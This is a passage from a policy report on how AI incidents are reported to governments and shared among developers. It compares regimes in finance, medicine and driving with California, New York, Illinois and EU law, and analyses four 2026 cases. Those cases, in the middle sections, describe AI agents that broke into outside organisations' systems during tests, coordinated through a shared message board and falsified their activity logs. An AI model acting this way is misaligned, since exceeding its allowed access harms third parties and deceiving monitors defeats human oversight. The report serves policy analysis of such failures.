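A wider review was more favourable. In the Intelligence Community OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), the inspectors general of seven departments and offices concluded that sharing had improved over two years, that agencies used the information appropriately, and that nobody knew of any harm to privacy. These findings are reassuring about compliance, including for people who feared that the Act would become a surveillance tool, but they don't establish how many attacks the shared information stopped.

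Supporters of the Act point to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that broke into American telecommunications networks. Wiley Rein argues that the Act enabled a stronger response, in which companies and the FBI contained the intruders in the United States and shared information with 80 other countries. The cooperation may well have worked, but we can't determine from a law firm's account of one case whether the companies would have shared information without the Act.

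The first lapse appears to have had limited effect on how much data companies shared, according to Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026). This could mean the protections matter less than business groups claim, but companies may also have kept sharing because they expected Congress to restore the protections, as it did. A permanent expiry would be a harsher test of how much the protections matter. Business associations have warned that it would endanger Gold Eagle, the Treasury's AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, which they say depends on the Act.

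A typical threat indicator is much easier to share than information about a dangerous AI capability. An internet address used by attackers fits in a short file, and a firewall can block it without anyone understanding the attack. A developer that receives an account of a model deceiving its testers has to read it, judge whether its own models might do the same, and design a new test. The small number of frontier developers makes this kind of exchange possible, but it also means that one developer's departure could remove much of the information shared through a channel, as happened to CISA in 2022.

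Secrecy also makes sharing harder. In 2023 CISA shared 2,315 classified indicators and defensive measures with a small group of infrastructure companies. It shared none in 2024 because it had decided that the successes of classified sharing did not justify the money and staff time required. Frontier AI developers may not be able to give up classified sharing, since some of what they know, such as how to get a model to produce a cyberweapon, could have military value.

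### Finance

Banks have far less choice about reporting than pilots or cybersecurity firms. When an American bank suspects that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves money laundering or certain other crimes, it must file a suspicious-activity report, usually within 30 days of detecting the transaction. The reports go to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which makes them available to investigators. Federal law protects the bank from customer lawsuits over the report and forbids it to tell the customer about the report.

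US financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year. Banks file many of these out of caution, because supervisors can punish them severely for missing a suspicious transaction, while an unnecessary report has few consequences.

Two attempts to measure how much investigators use bank reports gave very different impressions. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, surveyed its members and found that investigators followed up on a median of 4% of the members' suspicious-activity reports. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, estimated that more than 72% of personnel at six federal law enforcement agencies had used bank reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018.

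Both figures can be true. The GAO counted investigators who had used any report, including routine reports of large cash transactions, while the Institute counted reports that led someone to contact the bank. Investigators can search FinCEN's database without contacting anyone, so 4% probably understates how many reports get used. The Institute also had a reason to stress waste, since its members wanted lighter duties. Even 4% of 4.6 million reports would be 184,000 leads a year.

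Investigators' use of reports about suspected money laundering is a better measure of their effect than the number filed. But it doesn't show that criminals launder less money, partly because nobody knows how much they launder.

With only a few frontier AI developers, a reporting law is unlikely to produce millions of reports unless it also covers every firm that builds on their models. An office that received a few hundred could read them all. But a law that punishes only missing reports would still give developers an incentive to file too many, as it does for banks. The secrecy rule for banks transfers poorly, because a bank must keep its report from a customer who may be a criminal, whereas the organisation affected by an AI agent is usually a victim and needs to know.

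Fraud is also easier to recognise in reports than a new kind of AI failure. Investigators know what fraud looks like and can match a name or account number across reports from several banks. A new kind of AI failure has no name to search for until somebody has seen enough cases to describe it.

### Medicine

Medical-device reporting covers both accidents and near misses. Manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused, and about malfunctions that would probably cause such harm if they happened again. They normally have 30 days to report after learning of the event. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. Doctors and patients can report voluntarily.

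The law generally keeps a hospital's report out of private lawsuits, and a manufacturer's report does not count as an admission that its device was at fault. The FDA publishes many of the reports, without patients' names. It can investigate, issue warnings and, if necessary, order a recall.

A regulator can use these powers only if it learns about problems. In 1986 the GAO found that fewer than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA. At that time manufacturers had to report problems, but often they had not heard about them either. Congress extended this duty to hospitals in 1990.

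Reports that do arrive can be late or incomplete. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers to the US Food and Drug Administration* (Everhart and colleagues, 2025) examined more than four million manufacturers' reports from 2019 to 2022. Manufacturers filed about 71% of them on time, but took more than 180 days after learning of the event to file about 9%. Roughly 15% had a missing or invalid date, so nobody could tell whether they were late.

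The power morcellator, a surgical tool that cuts tissue into small pieces for removal, shows both the weakness of the system and what it can achieve. The tool could spread an undetected uterine cancer through the abdomen. The FDA cleared the first of these devices in 1991 but, according to a 2017 GAO report, received no reports of such spread until December 2013. After receiving a few reports, it reviewed the risk and in 2014 warned against using the device in most women having fibroids or the uterus removed. The reports changed medical practice within a year.

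One likely reason for the lack of reports is that the tool had worked as designed. A surgeon who later learned that a patient's cancer had spread could easily blame the disease rather than the tool. Users of AI systems face the same difficulty when a model gives plausible but harmful advice, because nothing visibly malfunctions. A duty to report malfunctions would miss such cases unless it also covered harm from a system that seemed to be working normally.

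The FDA at least knows which product a report concerns, because medical devices have registered manufacturers and model numbers, and most designs change slowly. An AI product may rely on another company's model, so a hospital reporting bad advice would need to record the model version, the instructions given to the model and the conversation. The product's supplier may be the only one with much of this information.

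The FDA can also act on what it learns, while no federal agency has comparable authority over frontier models in general. Bommasani and colleagues argue that this need not stop governments from collecting reports, because existing regulators could deal with some of the risks the reports uncover. For example, a medical regulator could act on a faulty diagnostic system. The reports would also show where no regulator has the necessary powers.

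### Automated driving

Crash reporting for automated cars is newer and more closely resembles frontier AI, with few companies and software that changes often. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American road-safety regulator, has required manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes involving automated driving. The reports alone cannot show which cars are safest because they do not include how far each company's fleet drove, and a company with more crashes may have had fewer per mile.

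Reporting systems also depend on honesty. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise's first reports to the regulator left out the dragging. The company recalled the software in 950 cars that November, and in 2024 it admitted to submitting a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

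The recall is evidence that a crash investigation can lead to a repair across a whole fleet within weeks, which is encouraging for other products that companies can update remotely. But the investigators had more than Cruise's written account to rely on, because the crash happened on a public street, emergency crews attended, and the car's cameras had recorded the dragging. When an AI agent misbehaves during an internal test, there may be no witnesses, and the developer may hold the only record.

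## What must developers tell governments, and what happened in the incidents of 2026?

AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta got into other organisations' computer systems in 2026, several during tests. The developers held most of the evidence. California and the European Union already had laws requiring developers to report serious AI incidents, but neither law clearly covered what had happened.

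### The state laws

California's SB 53 applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in an online archive, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, modifies them or takes a copy, and this results in death or bodily injury.
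- Harm results from a "catastrophic risk" that has come true.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; engaging, without meaningful human oversight, in a cyberattack or in conduct that would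 be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from information publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, risks from lawful federal government activity, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

Only the deception category can give an early warning. If a foreign intelligence service stole a model's weights, the developer would probably not have to report the theft until it led to an injury. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a report of the theft itself if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

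Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The report needs to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model, and the developer can amend it later. Members of the public can also send reports, but the office has to review only those from developers. According to CNA, a Singaporean news channel, fines under the law can reach $1 million per violation.

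Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. These summaries could alert the state to dangers in models that nobody outside the company has used, but they describe the company's own assessments and need not mention incidents.

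New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed an amendment in March 2026 that brought it closer to California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* lists the same four items for the report as in California. The definition of a critical safety incident in the New York State Senate's text also begins with unauthorised access to a model's weights. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes the definitions in New York and Illinois as essentially the same as California's.

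In New York, the reports go to the Department of Financial Services, which may pass them to the attorney general and other government bodies. From 2028, the department must give the governor and legislative leaders a yearly account of incidents that does not name companies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

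Illinois' SB 315 also takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to BillTrack50, a legislation tracker. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats California's four kinds of incident almost word for word. A developer has 72 hours to report an incident, starting when it learns enough facts to support a "reasonable belief" that one has occurred. In California, the time runs from "discovering" the incident, so a developer that is still investigating might argue that the deadline has not started. That argument would be harder to make in Illinois. Both states have the same 24-hour rule for imminent danger.

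From 2028, the largest developers in Illinois must also publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year. They must publish a summary of the audit and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audit covers the act's section on frameworks and disclosures, while the duty to report incidents is in the next section. An auditor would check that a company had a process for identifying incidents, but the act does not expressly require the auditor to check whether the company reported them.

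### The European duty

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission. Article 3 defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
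- a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations in EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

An agent that enters another company's systems without causing any of these results arguably falls outside the definition. The Commission's guidelines include cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but Fischer and Presta point out that the guidelines are not binding.

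A 2025 code of practice adds deadlines for developers that sign it. They have two days to make a first report on a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for the other kinds of serious harm. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

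| Law | Start | Deadline for an ordinary report | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force in 2026 | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours after reasonable belief | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| EU, AI Act | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Without undue delay; two to 15 days under the code | AI Office |

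### What Washington asks for

No American federal law requires AI developers in general to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models before it causes concrete harm, as CNA explained in September 2026. Some general laws may apply. Listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and every state requires notice when certain personal information leaks. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that misrepresents the safety of its products. An agent that breaks out of a test without taking personal data might trigger none of these laws.

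The federal government gets most of its information about new models through voluntary agreements. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI, a federal testing centre that has since become CAISSI, access to their models before public release. OpenAI and Anthropic had similar agreements from 2024 and renegotiated them. By then the centre had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The centre mainly assesses whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons.

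These five do not include Meta, though Tom's Hardware describes them as every major frontier laboratory in the United States. The centre has no permanent basis in law. Its previous director lasted four days in the job, after White House officials worried about his ties to Anthropic.

The June 2026 executive order gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models", according to Defense One (2026). Because the process is classified, outsiders cannot easily tell which models the government expects to review. In September, a group of advocates asked the president to publish the framework for these reviews (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

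Britain's AI Security Institute also relies on developers' consent for access to their models. With its American counterpart, it tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release in 2024. Access can depend on other governments too. The EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos because of American export control orders, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans*.

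Under these arrangements, governments learn what a model can do, but not necessarily what it has already done in the developer's own tests, because agreeing to hand over a model does not commit the developer to reporting incidents.

In October 2026, just after Anthropic disclosed the false visa applications and the false police tip, the White House's Super Intelligence Force also demanded incident reports. The Force called notifying those affected and repairing the harm a mandatory national security duty. It also said it would not tolerate late reports, according to RMF24's Polish news report *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. But the statement named no penalties, and UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays reporting by Axios, mentions no way of checking that companies comply.

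A task force cannot create a legal duty by announcing one, so its demand is political pressure unless an existing statute supports it. That pressure can still work, because the administration has other ways to hurt a company. In March, for example, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over autonomous weapons, a decision a federal judge later called "Orwellian".

On 17 October, the Force was still developing the reporting process it had promised. Its head, Jay Clayton, said then that it was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. The Force must also review how agencies hear about AI breaches and how they could respond with their existing powers, as Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) reports. Its recommendations are due on 1 February 2027, 120 days after its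 creation on 4 October. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta still found no federal law that clearly required companies to report such breakouts.

### Four cases

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. Around 1,200 agents had found a shared message board inside OpenAI's systems, and about 700 joined the attack. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that some agents falsified parts of their activity logs. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions and concluded that its customers' other models and data sets were unaffected, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*.

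OpenAI published a technical report and let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. The investigators could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or how well it had investigated and repaired the failure. They therefore could not establish when OpenAI knew enough to warn someone, which a regulator enforcing a deadline would need to know.

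The Hugging Face breach apparently prompted Anthropic to review more than 140,000 of its own test runs. It found three cases in which its Claude models had entered outside organisations' live systems, and announced them on 30 July. An official said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the European Commission before they went public.

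An OpenAI agent breached a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the Australian government, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. The company later apologised and admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner instead of completing its internal investigation first.

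Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test by an outside laboratory. Google said on 18 September that the model had treated those systems as part of the test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). It made this statement nearly two months after the incident, and only because *The Wall Street Journal* had asked for a comment.

| Case | Did a reporting duty apply? | Which government heard, and when? | How did it become public? |
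|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | California: no, according to state officials. EU: disputed | European Commission, before OpenAI announced its role on 21 July | Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI identified itself five days later |
| Anthropic and three organisations | California: not clearly. EU: disputed | European Commission, before the announcement | Anthropic announced it on 30 July |
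| OpenAI and the Medicare portal | California: not clearly. EU: doubtful, since the portal is Australian | Australia, a month after OpenAI discovered it | Press coverage in September |
| Google and three companies | California: not clearly. EU: disputed | No early notice reported | Google confirmed it on 18 September, after a newspaper's enquiry |

OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Commission in the two weeks before its enforcement powers began on 2 August. The prospect of fines may have encouraged them to do so, even though it was unclear whether they were required to. Two cases are too few to show that it did.

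A shorter deadline in the American state laws would not have helped Australia. If the laws' definitions had covered the Medicare breach, a 72-hour rule would have produced a report about four weeks earlier, but the report would have gone to a state office. California and Illinois allow their officials to pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. Neither list includes foreign governments or the organisation whose systems the agent entered.

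### Why California received no report

At a California Assembly hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to require reports of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

The finding is easy to understand for the three categories that require harm, since there were no reports of deaths, injuries or damage on the necessary scale. It is less obvious for deception, because falsifying activity logs looks like an attempt to subvert the developer's monitoring. The exception for evaluations covers only those designed to bring out such deception, and OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability. The case may therefore depend on whether the agents' behaviour showed a "materially increased" catastrophic risk.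 The act does not define that phrase, and reasonable people could disagree about whether it covers 700 agents attacking another company together.

The developer makes this judgement first, and SB 53 does not require it to tell the state about incidents it considered but decided not to report. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. Outsiders cannot easily check, because incident reports are exempt from public-records requests and the first yearly summary is not due until 2027.

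State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, believes that SB 1047 would have covered the breach. This is plausible because SB 1047 would have covered a model acting on its own if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. An analysis for the California Assembly had described SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor". Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation into the OpenAI breach, and that investigation does not depend on whether the company had to report the breach to the emergency office.

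### The European investigation

The Hugging Face breach happened before 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to impose fines under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. On 29 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Some of them concerned security, outside evaluations and how developers monitor their models in use, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Commission did not name the recipients.

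In October Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for digital policy, confirmed an investigation into OpenAI and Anthropic (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 14 October 2026). The Commission had judged the information the companies had volunteered insufficient and asked for more, including whether the breaches had affected organisations in the EU.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* later cited unnamed people who expected formal proceedings soon, though possibly not until January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. It had not found that either company broke the law. If the replies are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the models itself. The Commission can impose fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales.

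The companies' main defence would probably be that the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, have said that this exemption leaves Europeans unprotected. The Commission disagrees. According to Punto Informatico, one official told journalists that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market. The people who spoke to Bloomberg said another possible argument is that the breaches resulted from a failure to assess risks during internal research.

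The Commission's reading makes practical sense, because an agent inside another company's live systems is no longer confined to a laboratory. But on this reading, a developer that stopped an agent at the last barrier would have nothing to report, because there would be no effect on the EU market. Even after a breakout, the Commission would have to show that the event met the definition of a serious incident. It could accuse a company of poor risk assessment without proving that a serious incident occurred, so the case may end without settling when developers must report.

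### The case for narrow triggers and longer deadlines

Companies had argued for limited disclosure before these incidents. In March 2025 Google asked the US government to "avoid overbroad disclosure requirements" such as those under discussion in the EU, according to Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump*. Google thought policymakers had paid too much attention to risks and too little to the harm misguided regulation could do. It also wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models. A group of large business associations complained that different countries' rules were making AI more expensive to develop.

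The argument about multiple rules has some merit. From January 2027, one incident that met every definition would require reports to five offices under four different deadlines. The three states require very similar contents, so writing the reports would take less work than the number of reports suggests, but a company's lawyers would still have to decide four times whether the incident qualified.

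California and Illinois have a partial solution. California may accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of its own reporting requirements if the federal standards are at least roughly as strict. Illinois must name at least one such federal document if any qualifies. In California, a developer that chooses to comply with the federal standards and then fails to meet them violates state law. Voluntary federal guidance could therefore become enforceable against companies that opted into it. The reporting process that the Super Intelligence Force is developing might qualify, but the states would have to judge it once it exists.

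A narrow trigger also protects officials from trivial reports, which is the Frontier Model Forum's main argument. If a badly written broad trigger required a separate report for every agent that broke a rule, the Hugging Face attack alone could have produced about 700 reports. But a legislature can avoid this without excluding the event, by requiring one report per event.

A later deadline for the full analysis seems reasonable, since developers need time to establish what happened, but it is hard to see why a short first notice should take 15 days. OpenAI's apology to Australia weakens the case for longer deadlines, because the company concluded that it should not have waited for its full investigation. The laws of California, New York and Illinois all allow amended reports, so developers could also correct early mistakes.

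Companies hold different views, and some have changed theirs. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047, but after the summer's attack they called for a stronger SB 53.

### Proposed repairs

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the think tank Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, supports California's general approach, in which companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, and the government checks their claims. The report argues that this produces evidence for later laws without fixing detailed rules too early. It advises California to strengthen independent evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. It also says early decisions on how to sort incident information are important because other states and countries may copy them.

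Several contributors to the Carnegie report have since joined the regulator or the companies it regulates. One writer now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, another works at Anthropic, and a member of the report's advisory group works at OpenAI. These organisations have an interest in what the report recommends, but that does not make its advice wrong.

Zaheed Kara's brief for GovAI, published in September 2026, makes seven more specific recommendations. The first two would extend compulsory reporting to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Together they would cover most of the summer's cases. SB 53 already covers internal use, but usually only after severe harm, and it exempts some deception during evaluations. With an explicit rule on testing, the European Commission would not have to argue that the Act applies once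 a model escapes.

These two changes matter most, because a company with no duty to report an incident can keep it secret. They would also create the most work for officials. The Frontier Model Forum would object to compulsory reports of near misses. Its objection is stronger for agents that the first safeguard stopped than for agents that reached the open internet, so a legislature could start by requiring reports of the latter.

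Kara would also require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI chose the investigators and agreed limits on their inquiry. A compulsory investigation could examine the company's conduct from the first warning in May, including what managers did about that warning. The law would need to define "sufficiently serious" carefully, or developers might understate an incident to avoid an investigation.

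Another recommendation is to make the attribution of agents more reliable. Hugging Face might then have been able to contact OpenAI directly, instead of waiting until 21 July to learn whose agents had attacked it.

Kara calls for rules on which data developers must preserve. These would address a gap in SB 53, which requires developers to keep unredacted versions of their published safety documents for five years but has no comparable requirement for incident logs. Kara also recommends piloting a safe harbour for early and candid reports.

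His last recommendation is that developers be required to plan how to fix a failure after reporting it. An authority would check that they did so and make sure that the lessons reached the rest of the industry. California's emergency office must review developers' reports, but SB 53 does not require it to order repairs or warn other developers, and the office's yearly summary goes to the governor and the legislature. GovAI points out that the EU does not require developers to share lessons routinely either. A developer could therefore report a failure correctly to every government on the list while its competitors kept running tests with the same weakness.

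## What do developers tell one another, and what do governments tell developers?

The largest American developers can warn one another without waiting for a government to do it. Since March 2025 they have had a channel for this through the Frontier Model Forum, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023. Governments also hold information that developers need, such as intelligence about spies and the results of official tests, but there is no single channel for getting it to the people who protect the models.

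### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

All the Forum's members, which also include Amazon and Meta, signed the voluntary agreement. Lawyers and technical experts spent about a year deciding what it should cover, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The table gives examples of the three kinds of information and of what a recipient may do with each.

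| Kind of information | What a member might send | What a recipient may do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | A jailbreak, or a way to corrupt a model's training data | Test its own model and strengthen the safeguards |
| Threats | Technical signs that identify a group trying to steal a model | Search its own network for the same signs |
| Capabilities of concern | Evidence that a model can help make a biological weapon or operate autonomously | Design a test for the same ability |

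The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses of shared information, all limited to safety or security. For example, a member that receives a jailbreak may use it to generate artificial training examples and fix the same weakness in its own model, but not to make a more capable product. The Forum's May 2026 brief mentions no inspections or penalties to enforce these limits, and some information is hard to confine to one use. A company that hears a rival's unreleased model can work alone for days learns about a danger and also that such a model can be built.

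The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements keep exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. Its published updates don't explain how, so outsiders can't judge how securely members store a collection of working jailbreaks.

While preparing the agreement, the Frontier Model Forum tried out briefings on material members were publishing anyway. It helped notify researchers at other companies about jailbreaks Anthropic had found and about OpenAI's reports on misuse. By February 2026, members had also exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum had used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, which could serve either a legitimate researcher or an attacker.

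The Forum said in its May brief that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but it gave no example or figure. It could have reported how many members' models a shared jailbreak worked on before and after the warning. Readers could then see whether the warning had helped, without learning the method.

Outside reporting confirms at least that members use the channel. In April 2026, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies exchange information on unauthorised "distillation", in which someone trains a cheaper model on the answers of a more advanced one. The companies hope to get better at detecting copying and identifying who is responsible. OpenAI confirmed that it took part, but Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. Unnamed people familiar with the exchange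 said that doubts about antitrust law still limited it.

This report shows that rivals can cooperate, but distillation is an unusually easy case. American officials estimate that distillation costs the companies billions of dollars in profit each year, so each member has a commercial reason to help catch the copiers. The companies also argue that distillation is a safety problem because copied models often lack safeguards. But the report doesn't establish that any member's model became safer, and the Future of Life Institute found it unclear how members had used the agreement.

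The agreement may also cover escapes like those of summer 2026. An agent's escape from its test environment could count as a capability of concern, because that category includes autonomy, even though it is neither a jailbreak nor an attack on a model. OpenAI detected irregular activity in May, but Anthropic apparently began to review its own test runs only after the Hugging Face breach became public in July. A detailed warning in May could have prompted that review two months earlier. A voluntary agreement allows members to send such a warning but doesn't require them to.

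### An information-sharing centre for AI

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 promised a channel with a wider membership, an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) for AI. ISACs let firms in one sector, such as finance or energy, exchange information about threats. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the AI centre would be the first ISAC to cover a technology rather than a sector. The plan assigned the job to the Department of Homeland Security, the federal testing centre CAISI, and the White House's cyber office.

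Progress on the AI information-sharing centre has been slow. On 3 February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said that a draft memo was still passing between agencies and there was no timetable. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) quotes a description of the latest progress as an "ongoing policy dialogue". By December 2026 there was no clear sign that the centre had opened.

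Andersen had said the government wanted to get the design right so that industry would not feel it needed to build a separate group. Within six months, companies had built one, the Open Secure AI Alliance, to develop and share tools for AI safety and cyber defence. Nvidia announced it in July, days after the Hugging Face attack, and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit for open-source software, now runs it. Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) reports that the alliance's website lists more than 100 companies, including Microsoft, Hugging Face and the French developer Mistral, but not OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta.

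*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) makes the fullest case for a dedicated information-sharing centre, drawing on a workshop and interviews with leaders in industry, government and civil society. Participants ranked information and incident sharing second in importance among measures to protect AI, behind a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage, and sixth for cost-effectiveness. The centre would bring together developers, major deployers and government to exchange reports of incidents and near misses, as well as warnings about attackers.

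Gekker and colleagues argue that general cybersecurity channels aren't designed to collect reports of AI failures, remove the sensitive details and pass the lessons to competing companies. Speed matters more in AI than in many other industries, because a flaw found today may be irrelevant within months. They credit the Forum with some coordination but find gaps in its participation, security depth and routine operational exchange. A centre with permanent staff could receive a report, compare it with others, warn everyone affected and coordinate the response.

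The paper's claim that ISACs have proven effective elsewhere calls for some caution, because in cybersecurity it has been hard to count the attacks that sharing prevented. The paper's rankings also reflect the opinions of a small group of specialists. Three of the authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI companies and governments. They disclose that several recommendations could expand Irregular's market, though a sharing centre is not among their examples. RAND, the research institute where several co-authors work, had reviewers from outside the companies check for bias.

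The official centre might be narrower than the one in the paper. The Action Plan refers to sharing "AI-security threat information and intelligence" across critical infrastructure. A bank could use such a centre to learn about AI-written malware, and a developer could report an attempt to steal its model. But a developer's discovery that its model deceives testers might fall outside the centre's scope, and the Forum would remain the more obvious place to report it. A centre that accepted both kinds of report would need to separate them, since a bank has no use for instructions for getting a model to explain a pathogen.

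### How governments pass on intelligence

Developers face opponents they cannot investigate alone. Gekker and colleagues describe North Korean operatives who used stolen identities and AI-generated images to get technology jobs at American companies, and a former Google engineer convicted of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit. An employer sees one job application or one employee's downloads, while an intelligence agency may know that the same person has approached several companies, or who is paying that person.

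When an intelligence agency warns a developer about a threat, the developer's response can reveal how the agency learned of it. Suppose an intercepted message shows that a foreign intelligence service plans to recruit a particular engineer. If the company suddenly removes the engineer's access, the foreign service may realise that someone is reading its messages and change its methods. The agency then loses a source that might have helped protect other companies.

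Security clearances let a few people see such intelligence in full. Investigators examine a candidate's finances, foreign contacts, travel, drug use and employment history, and may require a polygraph. The company also needs a facility clearance to hold classified material on its premises. Even then, a cleared security manager who learns of a planned attack may be unable to tell uncleared engineers why they must urgently rebuild a system. Many AI researchers are foreign citizens, who generally can't get an American clearance.

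An agency can instead write a version for people without clearances, which describes the attackers' methods but not how the agency learned about them. This version reaches more engineers but omits detail they may need to judge how serious the threat is. On 3 December 2026, for example, the White House said that its AI task force and six companies had discussed recent discoveries in cryptography. It repeated the government's assessment that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A company can use such a conclusion to decide how urgently to act, but its engineers can't check it without the evidence.

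Gekker and colleagues suggest a way for governments to use secret knowledge to help developers without disclosing it. Government specialists could attack a developer's defences with its permission and then tell the company which ones failed. The company would learn what to repair without the agency having to reveal which foreign intelligence service uses the same technique.

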